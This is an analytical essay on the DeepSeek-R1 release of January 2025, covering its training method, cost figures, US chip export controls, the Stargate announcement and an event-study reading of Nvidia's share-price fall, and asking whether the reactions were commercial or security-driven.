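# The DeepSeek-R1 shock of January 2025: did markets or national-security officials carry it into policy and laboratory behaviour?

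## What DeepSeek released, and where US policy stood that week

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that DeepSeek, a company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released on 20 January 2025. It scored about as well on published tests as o1, the best reasoning model then sold by OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price and let anyone download the model for free. A week later Nvidia, the American firm whose chips most AI companies use for training, lost 17% of its market value in a day, and politicians in Washington and Beijing began to treat the model as part of a contest between their countries. In the following months, companies and governments made a series of decisions in which they might have been responding to prices and customers, or to officials' worries about national power. To tell these explanations apart, we first need to know what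 DeepSeek released and which US policies were already under way.

### The company

Liang Wenfeng founded and runs DeepSeek, with funding from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded in 2015. By 2021 Liang was buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project, and he reportedly acquired 10,000 A100s before the US restricted their sale to China. High-Flyer announced a research arm in April 2023 and spun it off as DeepSeek that July. Venture capitalists had shown little interest because they saw no quick way to cash out. In 2024 DeepSeek described itself as a research company with no immediate plans to commercialise, and Liang kept a low public profile until he met Chinese leaders in early 2025. DeepSeek therefore had a wealthy owner and no outside investors pressing for profit, which is relevant to its pricing.

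### The model

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps, and often checks or abandons them, before answering. OpenAI pioneered this type of model in 2024 but hid the steps from users. The Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1 displayed its steps, which was unusual at the time.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released in late December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. It does this with a "mixture of experts" design, in which most of the network is divided into separate blocks called experts. At each layer, a router picks eight of 256 experts for the token, and one more always runs.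 The arithmetic per token is therefore closer to that of a 37-billion-parameter model, which makes V3 much cheaper to train and run than if it used all its parameters.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the company turned V3 into a reasoner. They first made a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone: the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody gave it worked examples to imitate. The problems came from mathematics, coding and logic, where a simple rule can check the answer. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and what counted was how each one did against the rest of its group:

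advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. This method doesn't need the second large model that an older and more common method uses to predict rewards. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

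R1-Zero's output was hard to read and tended to mix Chinese and English. To make R1, the team began with a few thousand readable examples, ran more reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

R1's results were very close to o1's. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against o1's 79.2%, and 97.3% against 96.4% on another set of competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's model led on graduate-level science questions, 75.7% to 71.5%, and by a wide margin on a test of factual recall, 47.0% to 30.1%. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts 11 results available for both models and puts o1 ahead on six. Two of those six are a percentile and a rating from the same coding contest site, so the models were roughly even.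 The comparison warrants caution because DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, as o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. Companies also choose which benchmarks to publish, so Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better in ordinary use.

### Licence, distillation and price

In its release announcement, DeepSeek (2025) called R1 "fully open-source" and put it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. "Open-weight" is more accurate, because DeepSeek published the trained parameters, or weights, but not the training data. Anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is not truly open source without the data. For a business deciding whether to use R1, the missing data matters less than DeepSeek's inability to withdraw the weights.

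DeepSeek also released six smaller models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which it made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). It fine-tuned existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on the same 800,000 samples it had used for R1. The new terms allowed customers to train other models on the outputs they got from R1.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts January media reports that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had used distillation to build R1, training it on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their paper that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. They did acknowledge a less direct influence, since V3 was trained on ordinary web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

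DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Even general-purpose models without the long reasoning cost more than R1, at $10 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and $15 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's prices to margins, with DeepSeek selling at close to what it cost to run the model and OpenAI adding a large markup. Taboga points out that because R1's weights are open, any company can rent chips and offer the same model, so the cost of renting chips limits what any seller can charge for it.

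### What the cost figures cover

The most widely repeated figure in January 2025, a training cost of under $6 million, was for DeepSeek's V3 model and came from the V3 report of the month before. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1's own training until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a figure of $294,000. Both figures were calculated by multiplying hours of use on Nvidia's H800 chip by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

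| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
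| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The two figures add up to about $5.87 million for chip time in the runs that produced R1 from scratch. The V3 report states that its total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. The R1 total also excludes preparatory work with a smaller model on A100 chips. Neither figure includes salaries or the cost of buying the chips, which are counted at an hourly rate as though DeepSeek had rented 2,048 of them for two months.

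One doubt about these numbers was that DeepSeek had made them up. Epoch AI found this implausible, based on a rough calculation. A training run needs about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that in the chip hours DeepSeek reported, the chips would have run at about 23% of their theoretical top speed. Hiding extra chips would have made this percentage suspiciously high, but 23% is unremarkable. Epoch AI was more puzzled that the run had cost so much. Months before DeepSeek published a cost for the R1 stage, Epoch AI guessed it was about $1 million. The official figure was lower, at $294,000, though both are small next to the cost of V3.

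The other doubt is much stronger: the figures may be honest and still say little about what it cost DeepSeek to get there. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made this point the day after Nvidia's fall. Winter-Levy called the number almost certainly a marginal cost, one that ignores the data centres, the purchase of the chips and the large technical team. Gregory Allen, in *Written Testimony*, to the House science committee, added the hundreds of experiments that had to come before the final run, and said it was unfair to set $5 million beside the hundreds of millions that American firms need. (He also listed post-training as missing. The V3 total does include $10,000 of it, but none of the reinforcement learning that produced R1.)

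DeepSeek still does well in a fairer comparison, which sets the $5.576 million computing cost of training V3 against the same cost for other models. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which are 14 to 34 times larger. Some of that gap reflects improvements in methods over time, since V3 came after all three, but the rest looks like real efficiency.

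Most of what DeepSeek's total leaves out is capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets that last for years. In this industry, those are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. American companies were planning to spend enormous sums on them, including through Stargate, a joint venture announced that same week to build at least $100 billion of computing infrastructure.

### How DeepSeek could buy the chips

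US chip export controls, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The first big set, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip that stayed under either limit could still be sold without a licence.

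Nvidia did this. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a version of Nvidia's flagship H100 for the Chinese market, ran at 300, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. To make the older A800, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100 chips, which slowed their connections but left their processing power unchanged, as described in CSIS's *DeepSeek*. Slow connections are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, and DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into hiding the delays. But the H800 was still powerful, and selling it to China was legal.

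Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It did not announce tighter limits covering the H800 until 17 October 2023. Companies were supposed to get 30 days' notice, but regulators applied the rule to Nvidia the following Monday, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Nvidia then needed a licence to ship H800s to China. Chips already in China stayed there, and Winter-Levy wrote that DeepSeek had bought most of its training chips while the sales were legal.

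### Policy already under way

In January 2025, US officials issued one policy before R1 came out, and President Trump signed another three days after the release, before Nvidia's shares fell. Neither policy was a response to R1, though both are easy to mistake for one.

On 13 January, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) put into effect its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. Earlier controls had focused on China and a limited group of other countries. The law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the new rule required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for destinations that raised no security concern. BIS also gave countries allocations of computing power and counted chip exports against those allocations.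 The rule controlled model weights for the first time, but only those of certain advanced closed models, so it did not cover open-weight models like R1. Companies had until 15 May, 120 days after publication, to comply. The deadline never took effect, because the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025) on 23 January. He had already revoked Biden's AI order of October 2023. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under that order and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American "global AI dominance". He also gave them 180 days, until 22 July, to produce an AI action plan. The president's science adviser, his adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser were in charge of the plan. The new order's stated aims include economic competitiveness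 and national security, but it does not mention China, chip exports or any company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and its technical report, with the $5.576 million figure |
| 13 January 2025 | BIS issues the diffusion rule, which appears in the Federal Register on 15 January |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump begins his second term |
| 23 January | Trump signs the AI order |
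| 24 January | R1 shares first place with o1 and a Google model on one ranking in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app has overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US; Nvidia's shares fall 17% |
| 31 January | The AI order appears in the Federal Register |

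## How to tell a market response from a security response

In the commercial channel, a rival's release changes decisions through share prices, customers, costs and competition between firms, as when a company cuts its prices in response. In the security channel, it changes decisions because officials or legislators see a threat to national power or safety, as when an agency bans the rival's app from its phones. In a mixed route, a company with a commercial stake asks the government to act on national-security grounds. We expect a different pattern from each.

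| | Who acts first | How fast | With which tool | For what stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial channel | Investors, then company managers | Hours for share prices, weeks for products, months for budgets | Prices, new products, spending plans | Cost, demand, keeping up with rivals |
| Security channel | Officials and legislators | Days for a ban on government devices, months for a new rule | Bans, export licences, limits on foreign technology | National power, military use, data safety |
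| Mixed route | A company that stands to gain | Days for the request, months for the result | Letters and meetings, then any government tool | National security, usually with jobs attached |

The speeds are approximate. US officials, for example, took about ten months to announce a fix for the H800 loophole once they understood it. Markets and security officials can also respond in opposite ways at the same time. GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat?* reports that within weeks of R1's release, NASA and the US Navy had banned DeepSeek's models from their devices, while Microsoft and Amazon were already offering R1 to their cloud customers.

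### What evidence can and can't do

Political scientists use process tracing to test whether one event caused another in a single case. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes two main tests. One of them, the hoop test, looks for something that must be there if the explanation is true. The claim that R1 caused a policy fails this test if officials had settled on the policy before R1 came out. If they settled on it afterwards, the claim passes but gains very little support, since governments settle many things every month for other reasons.

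A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be very hard to account for unless the explanation were true, such as an internal memo ordering a new rule because of R1. Such a memo would come close to proving the explanation, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because most such memos stay private. Weaker evidence, called a "straw in the wind", makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely.

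Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decision is equally likely to be a security response or a commercial one. If officials cite national security for 90% of security responses and 60% of commercial ones, hearing them cite it raises the probability of a security response only from 50% to 60%. If a memo pointing to a security motive turns up in 20% of security cases and 2% of commercial ones, finding one raises the probability from 50% to 91%, while failing to find one lowers it only to 45%.

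Mahoney adds that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Every policy after 20 January passes on timing, so passing that test is almost no evidence that R1 caused the policy. A ban that R1 caused would also have to cover DeepSeek. Few policies do, so passing this test gives the causal claim some support. The claim also needs evidence of the steps in between. A medical examiner links a knife to a death through a severed vein, and someone who links R1 to an export rule needs to find the briefing, phone call or share-price chart that connected them.

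In my invented numbers, the two explanations are mutually exclusive, but real explanations often aren't. In a 2019 addendum to *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can also operate together or contain one another. Strong evidence of a security motive therefore doesn't rule out the commercial channel, and in the mixed route we should expect to find evidence of both.

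### Five tests for a decision

1. Was it planned before the shock? This is a hoop test, and usually the easiest to apply because the dates are public. R1 can't have caused a decision that came before it, though it may have changed the decision's size or speed later.
2. Who had the power to make it? Only the government can require an export licence, and only a company can cut its own prices. The answer identifies the last person in the chain, but not what moved them. An official might tighten a rule to protect an American firm's sales.
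3. What reason did they give at the time? Later accounts tend to adapt to how things turned out. Even a reason given on the day is usually a straw in the wind, unless it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a company asks for limits on its own sales.
4. Whom did it benefit? This points to a possible motive. It can't do much more, because plenty of firms profit from policies they did nothing to bring about.
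5. Would it probably have happened without the share-price fall, or without the security alarm? These need separate answers, since a decision might have required both or neither. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the answer has to rest on the other four tests and on comparisons with similar cases.

### Stargate, worked through

Stargate, the data-centre venture of January 2025, is a good first case because people often get the order of events wrong. American executives joined Trump to unveil it on 21 January, the day after R1's release, and technology shares plunged on the 27th. Altimetry, an investment newsletter, places the plunge two days after the release and before the unveiling. Babu, Sriram and Tong, writing for Reuters, blur the order the other way by saying DeepSeek emerged "less than a week after" the announcement.

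The plans were much older than R1. In March 2024, Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* relayed news of a project that included a supercomputer called Stargate. OpenAI's partner in that version was Microsoft, but OpenAI agreed to use Oracle's data centres about seven months before the White House event, according to Fortune (2025). Nover's *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* reports that builders were at work on the Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, by the summer of 2024.

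Stargate fails the first test as a response to R1. Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, said at the event that the partners had signed "yesterday", the day of R1's release. But The Japan Times (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Trump by phone days before the inauguration that the $100 billion deal was complete.

The other tests help explain what did produce the project. Private companies had the power to decide, because SoftBank took financial responsibility, OpenAI took operational responsibility, and the government put in no money. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told Trump the project would be impossible without him, and Son said the partners wouldn't have decided on it had Trump lost. But both men were standing beside the president, and Ellison had just said that ten buildings were already under construction. Scott Bade, an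 analyst at Eurasia Group, told Nover that the event was mostly about White House branding. Trump did offer practical help, promising emergency declarations so that the companies could generate their own electricity.

The stated reasons for Stargate mixed business with security. In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and SoftBank promised American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs and a "strategic capability" to protect national security. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) called China a competitor and said "others are competitors" too. Nobody at the event mentioned DeepSeek. Altman had already made the security argument in the Washington Post in 2024, writing about a contest between "democratic" and "authoritarian" AI, as To Vima recounts.

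OpenAI stood to gain the most from Stargate. The Information reports that in late 2024 Altman couldn't get enough server capacity from Microsoft and faced a lawsuit from Elon Musk, who was close to Trump. Stargate promised more computing power and put Altman next to the president. Jack Corrigan, a Georgetown University analyst, told Nover that OpenAI could use its operating role to favour itself even if other developers got access.

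Stargate was announced six days before the share-price fall, so the fall did not cause it. The buildings in Abilene would probably have gone up even without any worry about China, because OpenAI needed the servers. It is less certain that the White House ceremony or the $500 billion headline would have happened without that worry. By Son's account, he promised Trump $100 billion in December, Trump told him to go for $200 billion, and he came back with $500 billion. Stargate looks like a commercial project whose launch reflected both market and security concerns, and R1 caused neither the project nor the launch.

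R1 could still have affected whether the partners kept spending. Nover points out that if DeepSeek really could build a top model without huge data centres, Stargate's premise was in doubt. But continuing after 27 January was a separate decision, so it needs its own assessment under the five tests.

### Three traps

Share prices already reflect guesses about policy. Someone who sold Nvidia on 27 January may have thought that cheaper models would need fewer chips, or that Washington would now block more of Nvidia's sales to China. The first is a commercial judgement and the second is a forecast about officials, but both push the price down. Trump also threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips that same Monday, possibly as high as 100%, according to *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025). Nvidia relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer, so any measure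 of the fall that covers several days may include the effect of the tariff threat as well as that of DeepSeek.

Officials also learn of events from markets. Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" on the day the shares fell, a week after R1's release. Meyer thought the release had blindsided the administration just as it had investors. If so, the stock market might explain the timing of a later security measure but not its purpose. An official who wants to reverse investors' losses is responding commercially, while one who hears about R1 because of those losses and then worries about the Chinese military is responding to a security concern. Justin Sherman, who runs the consultancy Global Cyber Strategies, saw a risk of confusing the two and warned in GZERO Media against letting "stock market temperaments" steer policy.

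Companies also use security language for commercial ends. In Michigan Public's *Q&A* (2025), an NPR interview from 30 January, the interviewer asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whether Stargate needed to cost so much now that DeepSeek had raised the possibility of doing things more cheaply. He answered that America needed the infrastructure to keep its lead. When asked how DeepSeek possibly taking OpenAI's data differed from OpenAI training on other people's work without permission, he offered a comparison with library books and moved on to the "real competition between the U.S. and China". He may well believe this, but OpenAI had made the same argument for Stargate before the shares fell, and it would have suited the company whether or not R1 had alarmed anyone in government.

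### Why the channel matters for risk-taking

The channel may also affect how much danger developers are willing to accept. In the basic model of an AI race, from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers choose at each step whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and slow them down, but skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out their gains. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the possibility that customers find out a developer is unsafe and refuse its product.

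Suppose an unsafe firm works twice as fast as its one safe rival, and so takes two-thirds of the market. If customers catch it half the time and leave, its expected share drops to one-third. That is less than the half it would have had by taking precautions too, though the precautions also cost something. Customers can only punish the firm this way if they can see what it is doing and can leave, and a developer working in secret for a government may have no such customers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, and that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but less easily beyond a single state's borders.

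How much developers mind losing the race also matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which e measures "enmity" between developers. A developer gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. If the winner has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the gain from winning rather than losing is 0.9 × e, or 0.18 when e is 0.2 and 0.9 when e is 1. Developers with more to gain from winning have more reason to cut safety, which pushes their rivals to do the same. Treating a release as a national threat plausibly raises e, because a firm that loses customers can try again, while officials may find a hostile state's lead intolerable.

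Either channel can also persuade people that they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind in a simulated race, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. They were playing a simple game, so the result is only suggestive about people who run laboratories or ministries.

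Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from commerce. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The contest for a commercial prize accounts for 44% to 65% of the extra risk of catastrophe, depending on how dangerous full speed is. Most of the rest arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and the race would slow to the coordinated pace. R1's open release was a partial step towards this, though Gan notes that real releases are delayed and also reach foreign rivals.

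However, Gan infers the pull of the prize rather than observing it. The model assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and Gan sets the strength of the contest to whatever would explain that choice. Impatience and disregard for others' risk account for less than a tenth of the required pressure, so the rest is attributed to the contest. Any fear of a hostile state's lead would be included in that remainder, so the result can't show whether commercial or national rivalry is making the labs hurry.

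## Reading the fall in Nvidia's share price

Nvidia's shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January 2025 and fell 17% the following Monday. The fall alone doesn't show whether sellers were worried about demand for chips or about what the US government would do next, but its timing and the other shares that fell narrow the possibilities.

### The size of the loss

News reports put the loss at either $589 billion or $593 billion because they used different closing prices. *Stock Market Update* (2025), a daily summary from Briefing.com, lists Nvidia's close as $118.42, while NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* lists it as $118.58. The company had 24.49 billion shares in mid-November 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly filing. Multiplying that number by the fall per share gives $593 billion with the first price and $589 billion with the second.

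| Closing price | Fall per share | Fall in percent | Loss on 24.49 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $118.42 | $24.20 | 16.97% | $592.7 billion |
| $118.58 | $24.04 | 16.86% | $588.7 billion |

Reuters reported a loss of $592.7 billion, which matches the lower closing price exactly. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's US$589 billion DeepSeek rout is largest in market history* used $589 billion, and *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gave the same total with a fall of 16.86%. The 16-cent difference between the two closing prices accounts for the whole $4 billion gap, and probably arose because data services can differ on which trade counts as the last of the day.

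Either total was more than double the previous record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. The dollar record partly reflects how big the company had become. In percentage terms, this was Nvidia's worst day since March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic.

The next day, Nvidia's shares rose 8.8% to $128.86, according to Tuesday's *Stock Market Update* (2025), and so recovered about 43% of the loss. Other chip shares recovered much less. The main US index of chip companies, which had dropped 9.2% on Monday, rose only 1.1%. Axios' *How retail traders won the Nvidia rout on Monday* (2025) reports that small investors treated the low price as a bargain, and that customers of one large broker bought over 200,000 more Nvidia shares than they sold. At Monday's average price, those net purchases came to about $24 million, on a day when almost $100 billion of Nvidia shares changed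 hands, so they can't have moved the price much.

### Why investors waited a week

If share prices immediately reflected public information, Nvidia should have fallen in late December, when DeepSeek published the $5.576 million figure for V3, or on 21 January, the first US trading day after R1 came out. But Chiou (2025) reports in *US close* that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at a record on Thursday 23 January. Nvidia traded above $147 that day, according to FX Leaders' *Nvidia Faces $600 Billion Market Cap Loss During AI Market Crash*, so Friday's close was already about 3% lower. Bloomberg reports that Meta's shares hit a record that Friday after the company said it would spend far more on AI, so four days after R1's release, investors were still rewarding a company for planning to buy more chips.

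Many more people heard about DeepSeek's cost figure over the weekend, though the figure itself had not changed. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, tracked US Google searches for "DeepSeek", which jumped on the day of release, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1's release on 20 January and its "market recognition" on the 27th as separate events. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also centres on the 27th, but it took that date from the app rankings, the press and the share prices themselves, so it isn't independent evidence that public attention drove the selling.

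One possible trigger is the App Store ranking, where DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT on Sunday 26 January, which fits the timing of the fall. The ranking alone was a weak reason to sell Nvidia, because a popular chatbot needs more chips to serve its users, and downloads don't measure the cost of training. But it was evidence from outside the company that people liked the model. Investors had until then relied mostly on DeepSeek's own test scores, and a low training cost only matters if the model is good. The model's Chatbot Arena ranking on 24 January may have helped in the same way.

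Press coverage is harder to assess because journalists reported the ranking, the benchmark scores and the cost together. It could explain how fund managers who don't read technical reports learned of a number in one, but not why they found it alarming.

The most specific candidate explanation for the fall is an essay, *The Short Case for Nvidia Stock*, which Jeffrey Emanuel, a programmer and former hedge-fund analyst, published that weekend. (To short a share is to bet that its price will fall.) Emanuel argued that Nvidia's high profit margins faced several threats at once. Start-ups were making rival chips, large customers such as Google and Amazon were designing their own, new software was making it easier to switch away from Nvidia, and DeepSeek had shown how much could be done with less hardware. The essay circulated widely among investors before the markets opened.

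If Emanuel's essay moved the market, it was probably through the part about DeepSeek. Broadcom and Marvell help big technology companies design their own AI chips, so they stood to gain if those customers left Nvidia. Investors who accepted Emanuel's whole argument would not have sold both companies as hard as Nvidia. Yet on Monday Broadcom fell 17.4% and Marvell 19.1%, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

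The selling began in Asia, before US exchanges opened, which fits any trigger from the weekend. The ranking, much of the coverage and the essay all appeared while American markets were closed, so daily share prices can't be used to separate their effects. The safest explanation is that attention to information that was already public surged, with no single cause. Taboga takes a similar view and attributes the market's delayed reaction to the time it took for adoption data and outside analyses to circulate.

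### Which shares fell

Taboga measured returns over one trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's close. Hansen and Alpert (2025) covered the power companies in *AI Stock Rout*, a report for the investment research firm Morningstar.

| Share or index | Change | Main connection to AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | Sells chips | Taboga |
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% | Sells chips and chip-making equipment | Taboga |
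| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | Sells chips and chip-making equipment | Taboga |
| Vistra | −28% | Sells electricity | Hansen and Alpert |
| GE Vernova | −21.5% | Sells power equipment | Hansen and Alpert |
| Constellation Energy | −20.8% | Sells electricity, mostly nuclear | Hansen and Alpert |
| Uranium and nuclear fund | −11.1% | Holds nuclear energy shares | Hansen and Alpert |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | Buys and designs chips, sells models | Taboga |
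| Microsoft | −2.1% | Buys chips, backs OpenAI | Taboga |
| Amazon | +0.2% | Buys and designs chips, rents out computing | Taboga |
| Meta | +1.9% | Buys chips, gives models away | Taboga |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | | Taboga |

Companies that supply data centres lost heavily, while those that build them lost a little or gained. This is roughly what we would expect if investors had come to believe that good AI needs fewer chips. Nvidia would sell less, and Meta would get the same AI for less money. Alphabet and Microsoft are mixed cases, because they would save on chips but also sell AI services that a cheap rival could undercut.

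The electricity companies are the most informative part of the list. Vistra and Constellation were among the ten best performers in the S&P 500 in 2024 because investors expected data centres to need huge amounts of power (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). Fewer chips would need less power, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies told clients that day that DeepSeek could disrupt a business model that relied on advanced chips, computing power "and hence energy". Morningstar's index of US utilities fell 3.6%, but Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power all rose, so investors were not selling every utility.

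### Did investors fear something else?

Investors do not seem to have feared a wider conflict with China. Gold and oil often rise in a war scare, but both fell that day, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *S&P 500, Nasdaq Log Worst Day Since December on AI Fumble* (2025). Gold is imperfect evidence, because investors sometimes sell it to cover losses elsewhere. The rest of the stock market is stronger evidence. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies rose 0.7%, and a version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally gained 0.1%. Investors did buy government bonds, which pushed the yield on ten-year US debt down by a tenth of a percentage point. That suggests some general caution, but it could have been about AI spending as easily as about war.

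Expectations of tighter export controls are a better rival explanation, and they may account for part of Nvidia's fall. They can't explain the whole pattern, because an investor who expected tighter controls had no obvious reason to sell Vistra, which supplies electricity to Americans. Nvidia also lost about as much as Broadcom and less than Marvell, so there is no obvious extra loss to explain. That comparison isn't decisive, because tighter controls might have hurt those companies too.

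Another explanation, that investors expected Chinese models to take business from American ones, fits the losses poorly. If that had been the main fear, the sellers of American models should have fallen most, but Microsoft and Alphabet fell far less than the chip and power companies. Fear of competition may still explain why they fell at all. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares.

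The rival explanation that is hardest to rule out is that AI shares were already too expensive and DeepSeek gave nervous investors an excuse to sell. One market commentator in NBC Connecticut called the sell-off "selling first and asking questions later". Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024. Texas Pacific Land, which owns land in a part of Texas where investors hoped for data centres, had more than doubled in 2024 and was down over 11% during Monday's trading. The shares that had risen most were mostly those of companies supplying data centres, so nearly the same shares would have fallen whether investors were worried about high share prices or about chip demand.

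Palantir helps to separate the effect of high valuations from that of worry about chip demand. It sells AI software, not chips or power, and its 340% gain in 2024 was the largest in the S&P 500. If investors had been selling whatever had risen most, Palantir should have been among the biggest losers, but it fell only 4.4%. Meta rose, even though it had reached a record on Friday. Two companies are limited evidence, and the explanations are compatible, because Nvidia's high price rested on the chips that investors expected it to sell. High valuations probably made the fall larger, but worry about chip demand better explains which shares fell most.

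### What an event study can measure

The returns in the table are raw price changes, and some of each change would have happened anyway because the whole market moved. An event study tries to remove that part. The researcher uses a period before the event to estimate how a share usually moves with the market, then compares what happened during the event with what that relation predicts:

expected return = α + β × market return

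abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here α is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose Nvidia has an α of zero and a β of 2. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% on 27 January, so Nvidia's expected return is 2 × −1.5%, or −3%. Nvidia actually fell 17%, so its abnormal return is −17% minus −3%, or −14%. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives a cumulative abnormal return. The method would understate the shock here, because Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500 and its own fall lowered the index.

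Zhao, an accounting researcher at Singapore Management University, used a version of this method that also adjusts for differences in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. The second adjustment mattered that week because, on 27 January alone, Morningstar's category of large, fast-growing companies lost 3.1% while its category of large, cheaply priced companies gained 1.7%.

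Zhao asked whether companies that use generative AI gained from R1. The main sample had 3,474 US firms and left out AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao counted 733 firms as highly exposed because they had mentioned generative AI at least once in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls. Over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, their cumulative abnormal return was about 1.2 percentage points higher than the other firms', after adjusting for size, age, industry and several other characteristics. Across the 733 firms, that difference was worth about $200 billion, or a third of what Nvidia alone lost on Monday 27 January.

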